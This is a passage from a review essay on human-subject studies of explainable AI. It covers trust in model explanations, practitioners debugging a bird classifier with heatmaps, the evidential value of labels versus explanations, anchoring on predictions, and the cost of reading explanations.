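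The researchers took the term "trust junk" from earlier work on visualisation, where it means material that increases trust without a meaningful connection to the model. Participants recruited online saw eight candidates one at a time and judged whether each would pass, then answered questions about trust and fairness. They were using the model to help them decide, not testing it. In the Baseline condition (28 people), they saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note on who had built the model. The Model condition (27 people) added accuracy statistics. The Everything condition (28 people) included all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results. All the information was correct, but the researchers deliberately left out anything that would show how much the model depended on race and gender.

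| | Baseline | Model (accuracy added) | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 69.5% (the two conditions together) | | 82.6% |
| Overreliance | 75.3% (the two conditions together) | | 89.3% |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Rated fairness across race (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The results only partly support blaming the accuracy figure. Agreement and overreliance differed between the Everything condition and the other two, so accuracy statistics alone had no clear effect on either. The increase in trust from 16.8 to 20.1 was not statistically significant, although with fewer than 30 people per condition the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Ratings of racial fairness did differ across the conditions overall, and the average was as high with accuracy statistics alone as in the Everything condition. Ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics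 did not differ significantly.

Correll and colleagues had no condition with the charts and similar candidates but without the accuracy statistics, so the extra agreement could have come from the charts, the similar candidates' results, or a combination of these with the 93.7 per cent accuracy figure. That figure sounds excellent to anyone who doesn't know how many candidates pass. The similar candidates may have been particularly misleading because they were shown with their real results instead of the model's predictions, which made it harder to see that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

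In the Baseline condition, 12 of the 28 participants mentioned a problem with race or gender in the model's decisions, and fewer did so in the other two conditions. Across the whole study, nobody gave a fully correct account of what the model used, and only three people gave a partly correct one, such as "race" and "family income".

The extra material raised participants' agreement with the model, so they can't have ignored it. Explanations had the opposite effect in the 2022 dog-breed study, where they lowered ratings of a faulty model. The obvious difference is in what the explanations contained. SmoothGrad and TCAV calculate their results from the model itself, so they have at least a chance of exposing a spurious signal. The charts in the bar-exam study described the candidate and the data. They implied that the model had used grades and test scores, and participants had no way to find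 out that it hadn't.

### Where practitioners look first

In all of these studies, the researchers put the explanation on the screen, but someone debugging a model at work has to decide to open it. For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine-learning practitioners make that decision. Each had an hour to judge whether a company could deploy a classifier of ten bird species, supposedly left behind by an intern, and what needed fixing. They talked aloud as they worked. Their software offered SmoothGrad heatmaps, written lists of the features the model used for each species, notes from bird experts, and a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gave each label to each true class.

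The researchers had planted several faults. Some caused visible errors, such as when the model identified pine grosbeaks by the males' red colour and so mislabelled the yellow females. Others left the predicted labels correct, even though the model identified some gila woodpeckers by the cactus they were sitting on and hooded mergansers by the water around them.

Participants mostly looked at the parts of the confusion matrix where the numbers were bad. Balayn and colleagues report that they often forgot that a class with high accuracy could rest on the wrong features, and did not think of such faults unless the researchers nudged them. Some found one by accident while investigating an error, when they saw heatmaps for correctly labelled birds of the same species next to those for the mistakes and noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong thing. Participants identified an average of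 3.5 bugs with a way to fix them, but that figure includes discussion of four failures that the researchers raised. It excludes three of the most experienced participants, who found fewer than two each and did not want to look at the model's features at all.

The study had only 18 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how much the explanations helped, but it does suggest why a fault like the cactus goes unnoticed. Practitioners used the model's wrong predictions to decide where to look, so they had no reason to open the heatmaps for a species it identified accurately. Five participants instead read the written lists of features for the whole data set and quickly noticed that "cactus" and "water" were strange features to use for identifying birds. As with TCAV, the suspicious features had names, and participants could spot them without first finding a wrong prediction.

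Labels also affected how people read the heatmaps. Some participants assumed that if the model had labelled a bird correctly, the features highlighted in its heatmap must be relevant. They dismissed features highlighted on wrongly labelled birds as irrelevant, which was sometimes a mistake. Anyone who reads heatmaps this way will accept the cactus as a relevant feature for recognising a woodpecker. When the researchers pointed out the assumption, participants thought further about what might be wrong with the model.

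## When the predicted label is the better evidence

The practitioners who checked the bird classifier started with its mistakes and mostly missed the cactus. Starting there was still reasonable, because a wrong label can be much stronger evidence of a fault than an odd-looking heatmap. How much a tester can learn from the labels depends on the kind of fault and on what the tester knows.

### What a label is worth

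The numbers in this example are invented. A sound ten-breed classifier labels 90 per cent of photographs correctly, and one with a reset last layer labels 10 per cent correctly. A spurious model also labels 90 per cent correctly, because the photographs shown to the tester have the same backgrounds as its training data. Heatmaps look wrong to the tester on 60 per cent of photographs if the model has either fault, and on 30 per cent if it is sound. These figures give the following likelihood ratios.

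| What the tester sees | Reset layer against sound | Spurious against sound |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| A right label | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 |
| A heatmap that looks wrong | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| A heatmap that looks fine | 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 |

When observations are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three wrong labels and one right label favour a reset layer over a sound model by 9 × 9 × 9 ÷ 9, or 81 to 1. Four heatmaps that all look wrong favour a fault by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1. If one of the four looks fine, the ratio drops to about 4.6 to 1.

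How much this should change a tester's view depends on what they believed at the start. Suppose 80 per cent of the models they receive are sound, 10 per cent have a reset layer and 10 per cent are spurious. If three out of four predicted labels are wrong, the chance that the model is faulty rises to 91 per cent. Four odd heatmaps would raise it to 99 per cent, but the tester already has good reason to reject the model and can skip the heatmaps to save time.

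If all four labels are right, the tester can practically rule out a reset layer. The chance that the model is spurious rises slightly, from 10 to 11 per cent, because a reset layer was one of the alternatives. Four odd heatmaps would then raise it to 67 per cent, assuming the heatmaps are independent, which is doubtful. If some quirk of the method makes every heatmap from a given model look odd, four provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is only 20 per cent.

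So it makes sense to look at the labels first, but not to stop there when they are right, because correct labels are strong evidence against a reset layer but no evidence against a spurious signal. Participants in the 2020 dog-breed study came fairly close to this. They mostly pointed to the labels as the problem with the broken models and to the heatmaps as the problem with the spurious one. Some of the bird practitioners, however, mistakenly took a correct label as a sign that the highlighted features were relevant.

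### Testers who don't know the answer

The 81-to-1 figure also assumes that the tester knows the right breed. Someone who guesses at random among ten breeds will disagree with 90 per cent of any model's labels, so their disagreements are not evidence about how accurate the model is.

Partial knowledge helps less than one might expect. Suppose a tester names half of the breeds correctly, and the mistakes are spread evenly across the other nine breeds and are unrelated to the model's. The tester will disagree with the sound model on 54 per cent of photographs and with the reset one on 90 per cent. Each disagreement therefore raises the odds of a fault by a factor of only about 1.7, while each agreement lowers them by a factor of about 4.6. Three disagreements and one agreement leave the odds almost exactly where they started.

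A company can solve this problem by printing the correct breed next to the model's label. When nobody knows the correct answer, a heatmap may be better evidence than the label, because checking it can take a different kind of knowledge. A person who can't tell a beagle from a basset hound can still see when the heatmap highlights a canyon instead of the dog. A heatmap wouldn't help someone with no medical training check a model's reading of a chest X-ray, since they may not know where the disease should appear either.

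### Verifying an answer and checking a model

An explanation could also help people check whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. In their main example, a model predicts that a maze has a path to the exit and draws that path. Following the drawn path takes far less time than solving the maze and requires only knowing what counts as a path. This check works in only one direction, because a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution.

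Heatmaps and highlighted words rarely make a prediction easier to check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a model wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is a credible reason for the label, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Someone checking the label has to read the whole review to find that out, as they would without the highlights.

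Fok and Weld sorted 29 decision tasks from published studies by whether the explanations let people verify the model's answers. In the five tasks where they could, people working with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people who saw only the model's answers and confidence also outperformed both. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known. Four of the five successes were question-answering tasks with written explanations, so the type of task could account for some of the difference.

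Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions, and they allow that explanations exposing a model's reasoning may well help with debugging. The beagle in the canyon shows why the limit matters. A heatmap highlighting the rock is a nuisance to someone who has to name the breed, because it might lead them to reject a correct label, and if it doesn't, they still have to identify the dog themselves. But the same heatmap is useful to someone deciding whether the model is fit for use, because it shows that the model relied on the rock.

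*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation, for the purpose of studying decisions, as a function of the input and the prediction. Someone who had the photograph and the label, and could compute that function, would learn nothing more about the breed from seeing the explanation. But computing a real heatmap also takes the model's parameters, which a tester can't read. A heatmap can therefore contain information about the model that is in neither the photograph nor the label.

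### Good, bad and random heatmaps

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas tested whether bad heatmaps make people trust a model less. They had 1,058 online workers guess people's ages from photographs of faces. Some workers guessed alone, some saw the model's prediction, and three groups saw the prediction with a heatmap. All the predictions came from the same accurate model, so the three heatmap groups differed only in the heatmaps they saw. One saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps from that model. Another saw heatmaps from a second model, trained on photographs with background brightness tied to the person's age. The third saw random patches of heat near the edge of the picture.

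| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Prediction | 8.4 | |
| Prediction and its own heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the spurious model's heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Adding a heatmap of any kind made no significant difference to people's accuracy or to their trust in the model, which the researchers measured by how close people's answers came to the model's. Some participants saw that the heatmaps were bad but went with the model's predictions anyway. One wrote that the model had done a poor job of recognising the face, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

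The result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Chu and colleagues planned the study to detect differences of one year, and the largest gap between the heatmap groups was 0.7 years. Their estimates for trust are consistent with random heatmaps moving people's answers almost a year and a half further from the model's. The ratings are hard to interpret because participants were answering two questions at once, whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A heatmap that highlights a wall can be easy to understand without seeming reasonable.

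The participants also had good reason to go with the predictions. The model was accurate whatever heatmap appeared beside it, and anyone who abandoned it because of a bad heatmap would probably have made a larger error. They were asked to guess ages, not to judge whether the model was fit for use. The study therefore suggests that people give heatmaps little weight when they have a useful prediction, but it doesn't show that the participants would have approved a faulty model. The quoted participant was in a weak position to judge the predictions, though, because people who are ten years off on average when they guess alone will notice only large errors.

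### Faults that a machine can find

Heatmaps may have little effect on people because they contain little information about the fault. The 2022 dog-breed study suggested this, since heatmaps from the normal model matched the ideal map of the text tag about as well as those from the spurious model. In a reply to that study, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that similarity scores are hard to interpret. They replaced the human tester with a detector, a machine-learning model that predicts from one explanation whether it came from a spurious model.

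For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and noise across the whole picture), the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal classifiers on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. Its score is the share it got right, so guessing would score about 0.5. With Integrated Gradients heatmaps, it scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on another. If the detector was wrong equally often about both kinds of classifier, a score of 0.80 would mean a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 for a single heatmap.

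A similarity score compares each heatmap with one ideal picture, whereas the detector could use any regular difference between the two kinds of model. It apparently used differences that a person wouldn't think to look for. Cardozo and colleagues also made artificial "ideal" heatmaps, with all the heat on the signal for a spurious model and on the shape for a normal one. For pictures that had no signal and belonged to a class the signal never accompanied in training, the ideal heatmaps were the same for both kinds of model, so the detector could only guess. With real heatmaps of such pictures from the second set of shapes, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time.

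Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often can't perceive this information, but they didn't test any people. Their detector also had a large advantage, because it had learned from the explanations of 140 classifiers that the researchers had already labelled, half of which had the same signal it had to detect. A tester usually has one unfamiliar model and no such collection. The study therefore shows only that a detector trained on labelled examples can find the information in the heatmaps.

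### How much people get from a correct explanation

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 participants looked at curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. Every curve was random except for one short stretch, which contained a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. A heatmap highlighted a stretch of the curve without indicating the class. Participants practiced with 20 predictions that received feedback, then made 20 without it. They had no label or knowledge of the subject to rely on, so they had to use the heatmap.

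The researchers had written the AI's rule themselves, so they could control how correct the heatmaps were. The highlight covered the right stretch completely for one group, and was shifted for the others so that 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it was in the right place. Participants correctly predicted 69.0 per cent of the AI's answers with fully correct heatmaps, and 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 per cent as the heatmaps became less correct. Their accuracy was clearly lower at 70 per cent correctness than at 100 per cent. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, and going from 70 to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference.

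People can use a correct heatmap better than a badly misplaced one, but many couldn't use even a fully correct one. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 80 per cent of the answers right, and many of the rest did little better than chance. Only 14 could describe the AI's rule. When the heatmaps were 55 per cent correct, participants were practically guessing, yet 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

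The experiment can't show whether people would recognise a bad reason, because the simulated AI always followed the true rule. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so the near-chance results at 70 and 55 per cent could mean either that the heatmaps no longer contained anything useful or that they drew people's attention to the wrong part of the curve.

### When language models read the explanations

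A written explanation can state the rule outright, so people might miss less of it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that language models gave for their own answers. A model might decide whether a patient had heart disease and explain why. A reader then predicted the model's answer for another patient who differed in one or two respects. The readers were five language models, not people, and the researchers also tested explanations from four of them.

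The readers saw the model's answer for the first patient even without the explanation, so any gain was beyond what the label alone provided. For Qwen 3 32B, one of the 18 models tested, the explanations raised the readers' average accuracy from 71.2 to 81.4 per cent, which is 36 per cent of the possible improvement. Across the models, this share ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. About 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction.

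Much of this gain may have little to do with the model's actual reasons. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, readers still made 28 to 33 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 30 to 36 per cent with the original explanation. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasoning that another capable model could have supplied, which is unlikely to reveal a fault peculiar to one model. The explanations also corrected the readers' bias towards expecting the answer to change from one patient to the next.

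Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a similar task to 28 people and two language models. Each had to predict how GPT-4 would answer a yes-or-no question after seeing its answer to a related one. Adding GPT-4's explanation raised the people's accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language models' accuracy rose by about 15 and 31 percentage points.

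The comparison between people and language models isn't a fair one, so it is only weak evidence that people fail to extract information that is present in the text. The people saw only a subset of the explanations, all from GPT-4, while the averages for the language models cover explanations from three models. The language models could apparently also decline to guess when they had too little information, so some of their improvement may have come from guessing more often once they had an explanation.

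The explanations had a much larger effect on people's confidence, which rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth also describe participants who predicted correctly at first but changed their minds after reading a plausible detail. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

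## Anchoring on the prediction

A tester who gives labels a lot of weight may be reasoning well, since a wrong label can be strong evidence of a fault. But people may also give a label too much weight because they saw it first. Psychologists call this anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman described one experiment on it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

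The wheel's number has nothing to do with the United Nations, so any influence it has on people's answers is a mistake. But when a model is right nine times out of ten, it is usually sensible to move towards its answer, so researchers have to show that people moved further than the evidence justified.

### One label, or a first impression of the model

A tester who reads "beagle" before looking at the photograph may see a beagle where they would otherwise have hesitated between a beagle and a basset hound. This affects whether they judge that label correct. A tester can also anchor on an early impression of the model. If its first ten labels are right, they may decide the model is good and give too little weight to later mistakes. This affects whether they judge the model fit for use, and it can happen even if they examine every photograph before reading the label.

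A label could also change what a tester sees in the heatmap. Suppose the heat covers the edge of the beagle's ear and some of the canyon wall behind it. The tester may think the heatmap highlights the ear if they have read the correct label, but the wall if they have read "Saint Bernard". This is different from ignoring the heatmap, because the tester has looked at it, can describe it and may honestly give it as the reason for their verdict. Researchers could test which is happening by showing people the same heatmap before or after the label and asking what it highlights. If people ignore heatmaps, the order should make no difference to their descriptions.

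A tester who reads heatmaps this way will be too easily reassured by them. In the invented example from the previous section, heatmaps look wrong on 60 per cent of photographs if the model is faulty and on 30 per cent if it is sound. If correct labels lead the tester to excuse half of the heatmaps that look wrong, 70 per cent of the faulty model's heatmaps will look fine, as will 85 per cent of the sound model's. The likelihood ratio for a heatmap that looks fine rises from 0.57 to 0.82, so such a heatmap is weaker evidence that the model is sound, but the tester has no way of noticing the change.

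The bird practitioners who took a correct label as a sign that the highlighted features were relevant came close to anchoring on the prediction. But they may instead have been following a mistaken rule, which they would have applied whether they saw the label or the highlighted features first.

### Measuring how far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure the pull of a prediction with a quantity called weight of advice:

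weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone thinks an apartment sold for $800,000. A model predicts $1,200,000, and the person changes their estimate to $1,100,000. They have moved $300,000 of the $400,000 between their first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.75. The weight is 0 for a person who ignores the advice and 1 for a person who adopts it. It is undefined if the first estimate already equals the advice. It also doesn't suit labels such as dog breeds, which have no values in between, so studies of labels usually count how often people switch.

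A weight of 0.75 may be too low. Suppose that neither the person nor the model tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. If the person's errors are typically of size *p* and the model's of size *m*, the weight on the model's prediction that gives the smallest expected squared error is *p*² ÷ (*p*² + *m*²). If the person's errors are twice as large as the model's, this weight is 0.8, so our apartment guesser should have moved slightly further toward the prediction.

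A high weight on the model's prediction is evidence of bias only if it exceeds what the model's accuracy warrants, or if it stays high on cases where the person could have seen that the model was wrong. A low weight doesn't rule out anchoring, because the person may have anchored on their own first estimate.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. The workers used a model's predictions to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The researchers judged whether workers had detected a mistake by how far their estimates were from the model's, and did not ask them whether the model was faulty.

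The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Some people saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the coefficients, and the other half saw only the prediction. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions agreed on almost every apartment. Any difference in estimates among the four groups with a model therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

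The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. This worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments but badly for small ones with many bathrooms. The researchers put two such small apartments at the end of the test. The first was a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The second was an invented one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and both models predicted about $1.5 million.

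In the first experiment (1,250 people), participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price estimate. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, missing by $132,000 on average, while the other groups missed by $206,000 to $261,000. But understanding the model better did not lead people to follow it more closely on the ten ordinary apartments. On the invented apartment, people who could see coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't.

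That last result is the paper's best-known finding, and many readers would have expected the opposite, because anyone who saw the coefficients could work out that three bathrooms had added over a million dollars to the price of a small apartment. But the effect was small. The reported test implies that showing the coefficients accounted for just under 1 per cent of the variation in how far people departed from the model. In a repeat with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, the share was about 3 per cent.

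Simply seeing a prediction had a larger effect. On the real apartment with two bathrooms, the estimates of people who had a model were further from the true price than those of people who had none. Calculated from the reported tests, the gap was a little over half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary) in both experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that participants had anchored on the prediction.

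Participants may not have been wrong to be influenced by the model. On the ten ordinary apartments, people without a model were off by $331,000 on average, and people with one by between $232,000 and $248,000. The two-feature model was off by about $178,000 on average, based on the figures in the appendix, so participants would have done better on those apartments by copying it. In a training phase, they had compared its predictions with the actual prices of ten other apartments. Someone who has seen a model do fairly well has a good reason to give weight to its later predictions, even though this will make their own estimate worse when a prediction happens to be bad.

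### People who estimated first

In another experiment, 999 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there was a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the prediction beside their first estimate, and gave a final estimate. Some were told that the predictions came from a "human expert".

The average weight of advice was 0.64 in both groups that saw coefficients, 0.55 and 0.60 in the groups that didn't, and 0.61 with the human expert. The researchers had planned to compare the two-feature model with coefficients to the eight-feature model without them, and they found no reliable difference. In an appendix analysis that pools the groups, people gave slightly more weight to models whose coefficients they could see.

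On average, these weights look too low given the model's accuracy. Putting the average errors of $331,000 and $178,000 into the formula gives an ideal weight of about 0.78. This is a rough figure, because the $331,000 comes from a different experiment in which people had more practice. The ideal weight would be higher if people and the model tend to make the same mistakes, which seems likely. Participants may have anchored on their own first estimates, which were still on the screen.

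(The paper defines weight of advice with absolute values, so a person who moves away from the advice gets a positive score too. Someone who went from $800,000 down to $700,000 after seeing $1,200,000 would score 0.25 instead of −0.25. This can only make the averages look higher.)

This time, people who saw coefficients were no worse than the others at correcting the two inflated prices. Asking people for their own answer first has since become a common way to try to reduce reliance on models. This experiment only weakly supports that practice, because it compared ways of presenting the model and did not randomly assign people to estimate first or last.

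### Anchoring or too much information

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two reasons why visible coefficients had done harm in the earlier experiments but not in this one. The first was that, in the earlier experiments, people's guesses of what the model would predict stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. People who understood the two-feature model made better guesses, which for an overpriced apartment meant higher ones, and they may have anchored on those. The second was information overload, since a screen full of coefficients may have kept people from noticing that the apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom. People who had estimated every price before seeing the model had already had a chance to notice.

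To separate these, the researchers ran a final experiment with 800 people and the two-feature model. They dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, and told half the participants that an apartment's unusual combination of features made it a possible outlier. They also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

| Average estimate | One bedroom, three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | One bedroom, three bathrooms, 350 sq ft |
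|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Coefficients visible, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Coefficients hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients visible, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Coefficients hidden, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people again stayed closer to the model's prediction if they saw its coefficients. The difference was about $110,000 on each apartment, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. Since these people had not guessed the model's prediction, they can't have anchored on a guess. With the message, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was too small to distinguish from chance for the smaller one.

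This is evidence that the coefficients did harm by overloading people, but it isn't conclusive. The message also lowered the estimates of people who saw no coefficients, and they had little on the screen to overload them. Besides directing attention to the bathrooms, calling an apartment a possible outlier suggests that the model may be wrong about it, which gives even people who had already noticed the bathrooms a reason to depart from the prediction. The coefficients may also have made the predicted price more persuasive by showing how the model had arrived at it. The researchers did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so nobody knows how many had overlooked the odd layout.

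The experiment doesn't rule out anchoring on the prediction itself. The paper says that dropping the guessing step removed the potential for anchoring, but every participant still saw the model's price before giving their own. If all four groups shared an anchor, comparing them would not reveal it. The evidence for this kind of anchoring still comes from the comparison with people who had no model, and the final experiment had no such group.

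An explanation could also lead people to rely on the prediction by overloading them. If coefficients distracted people from the apartment, a heatmap might distract a tester from the dog, leaving too little attention to check the prediction.

### Meeting a model's strengths or weaknesses first

The apartment studies are about anchors on single cases, but Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, studied first impressions of a model. They gave students a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions such as cutting a carrot, and asked them to find out whether the cooks were following a list of kitchen rules. Four of the rules involved things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. Half of the students saw the tool's strengths first and half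 saw its weaknesses first. Some students in each group also saw explanations, which marked the relevant parts of the video and listed what the tool had detected there.

The researchers analysed answers from 110 students. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules. The order accounted for 5.8 per cent of the variation in mistakes, which is a difference of about half a standard deviation. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be between 0.1 and 0.9 standard deviations. Explanations had no detectable effect on mistakes, and the researchers found no sign that explanations reduced the effect of the order.

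These mistakes don't have to come from a bias. Students who met the tool's strengths first had seen it do well on carrots before they reached the pineapple rules, so it was reasonable, on the evidence they had, to trust it. The answers students gave after finishing all the rules are a better test of bias, because by then everyone had worked through the same list. In those answers, students who had met the weaknesses first underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at, and the order accounted for 5.6 per cent of the variation. This comparison isn't perfect either, because the students chose what to search for and which videos to watch, and a bad start may have led them to look at less of what the tool could do.

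Students who saw the system's weaknesses first reported using the explanations less. A tester who sees several wrong labels at the start might likewise stop reading the heatmaps and judge the model only by its labels. The effect was small, accounting for 3 per cent of the variation, and was based on the students' recollection of what they did.

The explanations made students more confident about what the tool would find in a new picture, but the students were correct about 60 per cent of the time with or without them. Guessing would have been correct 50 per cent of the time.

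### When people teach or correct the model

Anchoring may do more damage when people's answers go back into the model, because a person who accepts a wrong prediction adds it to the training data and the model then learns its own mistake. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2021) studied people who teach a model by labelling examples that it selects. They compared showing the example alone, the example with the model's prediction, and the example with both the prediction and an explanation. They list anchoring on the model's judgement and extra mental work as drawbacks of the explanations, although explanations also helped people judge how far to trust the model. If explanations make people anchor more on a wrong prediction, they can't also be the evidence that people overlooked and that would have corrected it.

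*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) had people correct the explanations instead. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box marking the part that had supposedly led a model to detect a face. Every photograph contained a face, so the prediction was always right and only the box could be wrong. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. There was no real model, so the researchers could choose when the mistakes appeared.

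In one experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and 60 per cent of the boxes were correct overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second for some people, fell from 80 to 40 for others, and stayed the same for the rest. If early impressions had a strong effect, people who started with mostly correct boxes should have later accepted too many incorrect ones.

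The three groups hardly differed. On average, participants' boxes covered 75 or 76 per cent of the true face area in each group, and ratings of trust and accuracy were almost identical. The one clear effect of order was in difficult photographs where the model had misplaced its box. Participants' final boxes overlapped those boxes by 19 per cent if the model had started badly, and by 24 per cent in the other two groups.

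In the other experiment, 354 people worked through two sets of photographs and were told in between that the model had been updated. In the first set, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the boxes were correct, depending on the participant, and the second set was the same for everyone. The accuracy of the first set had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with the model in the second. Participants may have treated the updated model as a new one, which would have been sensible.

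The model's boxes influenced people mainly when the photograph was difficult and they couldn't see the answer for themselves. Half of the misplaced boxes in the first experiment still covered a quarter of the face, so someone who corrected every box perfectly would overlap with the model's misplaced boxes by 12.5 per cent on average. The actual overlap was 14 per cent for easy photographs and 22 per cent for difficult ones.

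Pesenti and colleagues argue that the study by Nourani and colleagues doesn't settle how order affects people who correct a model's explanations, because its kitchen task let people choose what to inspect and gave them no way to correct the model. Their own task was closer to debugging, but the explanation was the only thing participants could judge, so the study can't show whether a correct label would have made a misplaced box look acceptable. It does show that people will look at an explanation and reject it when their task is to judge it.

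### Too small, and often in the wrong direction

Anchoring cannot explain why participants in the 2020 dog-breed study rejected models with wrong labels. Someone who anchors on "Saint Bernard" should be more inclined to accept that the dog is a Saint Bernard. The participants noticed that the labels were wrong, so they were comparing them with what they knew about dogs.

The effects described here are also too small to explain the difference in ratings. They range from almost nothing to a little over half a standard deviation. If ratings of a model have a standard deviation of about one point on a five-point scale, the largest effect would move the average by about half a point. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, the average rating of the sound model was nearly 2.5 points higher than that of the model trained on random labels.

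Anchoring can have more effect when a model's labels are right but its reasons are wrong. In the 2022 dog-breed study, most people who saw explanations gave the spurious model a middling rating of 3. They may have formed a good impression from the labels and adjusted it too little. But the study's SmoothGrad heatmaps were poor evidence of the fault, so an unbiased tester might also have given the model a 3.

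None of these experiments varied whether people saw the label before or after a heatmap and then asked if the model was fit for use. They were also short, with at most 80 photographs. A developer who has watched a model label thousands of photographs correctly will have a much firmer impression of it before seeing an odd heatmap, and that impression could have a larger effect than any measured here.

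## The effort of reading an explanation

A developer whose model has labelled thousands of photographs correctly may never open a heatmap, because it hardly seems worth the time. According to the cost-benefit account, people read an explanation if they expect to gain enough from it to justify the time and attention it takes. On this account, skipping an explanation may be a sensible choice, whereas anchoring is an error of judgement.

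### What thirty seconds of reading is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester receives models whose labels all look good, but 20 per cent of the models are faulty. A tester who goes by the labels approves every model. Reading the explanations would expose half the faulty ones, and each correct verdict earns 50 cents. A tester who reads them therefore corrects the verdict on one model in ten and earns an average of 5 cents more per model. If reading takes thirty seconds per model and the tester's time is worth $12 an hour, it costs 10 cents per model, so the tester is better off not reading.

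The tester would break even if 40 per cent of the models were faulty, if a correct verdict earned a dollar, or if reading took only fifteen seconds. But if the explanations also led the tester to reject one sound model in twenty, these false alarms would reduce the gain from 5 cents to 3.

The gain a tester expects also depends on how common they think hidden faults are. Someone who forgets about these faults, as the bird practitioners often did, expects no gain, so even an explanation that is very quick to read would seem pointless to them.

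A choice that is sensible for the tester can be bad for the company. If selling a faulty model costs the company $1,000, having the tester read the explanations is worth $100 per model to the company, but the tester skips them to save 10 cents' worth of their own time.

### Mazes with a path drawn in

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this account in five studies with 731 online workers, most of whom were paid $12 an hour. The workers had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions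 that workers accepted, but did not ask the workers whether the AI was faulty.

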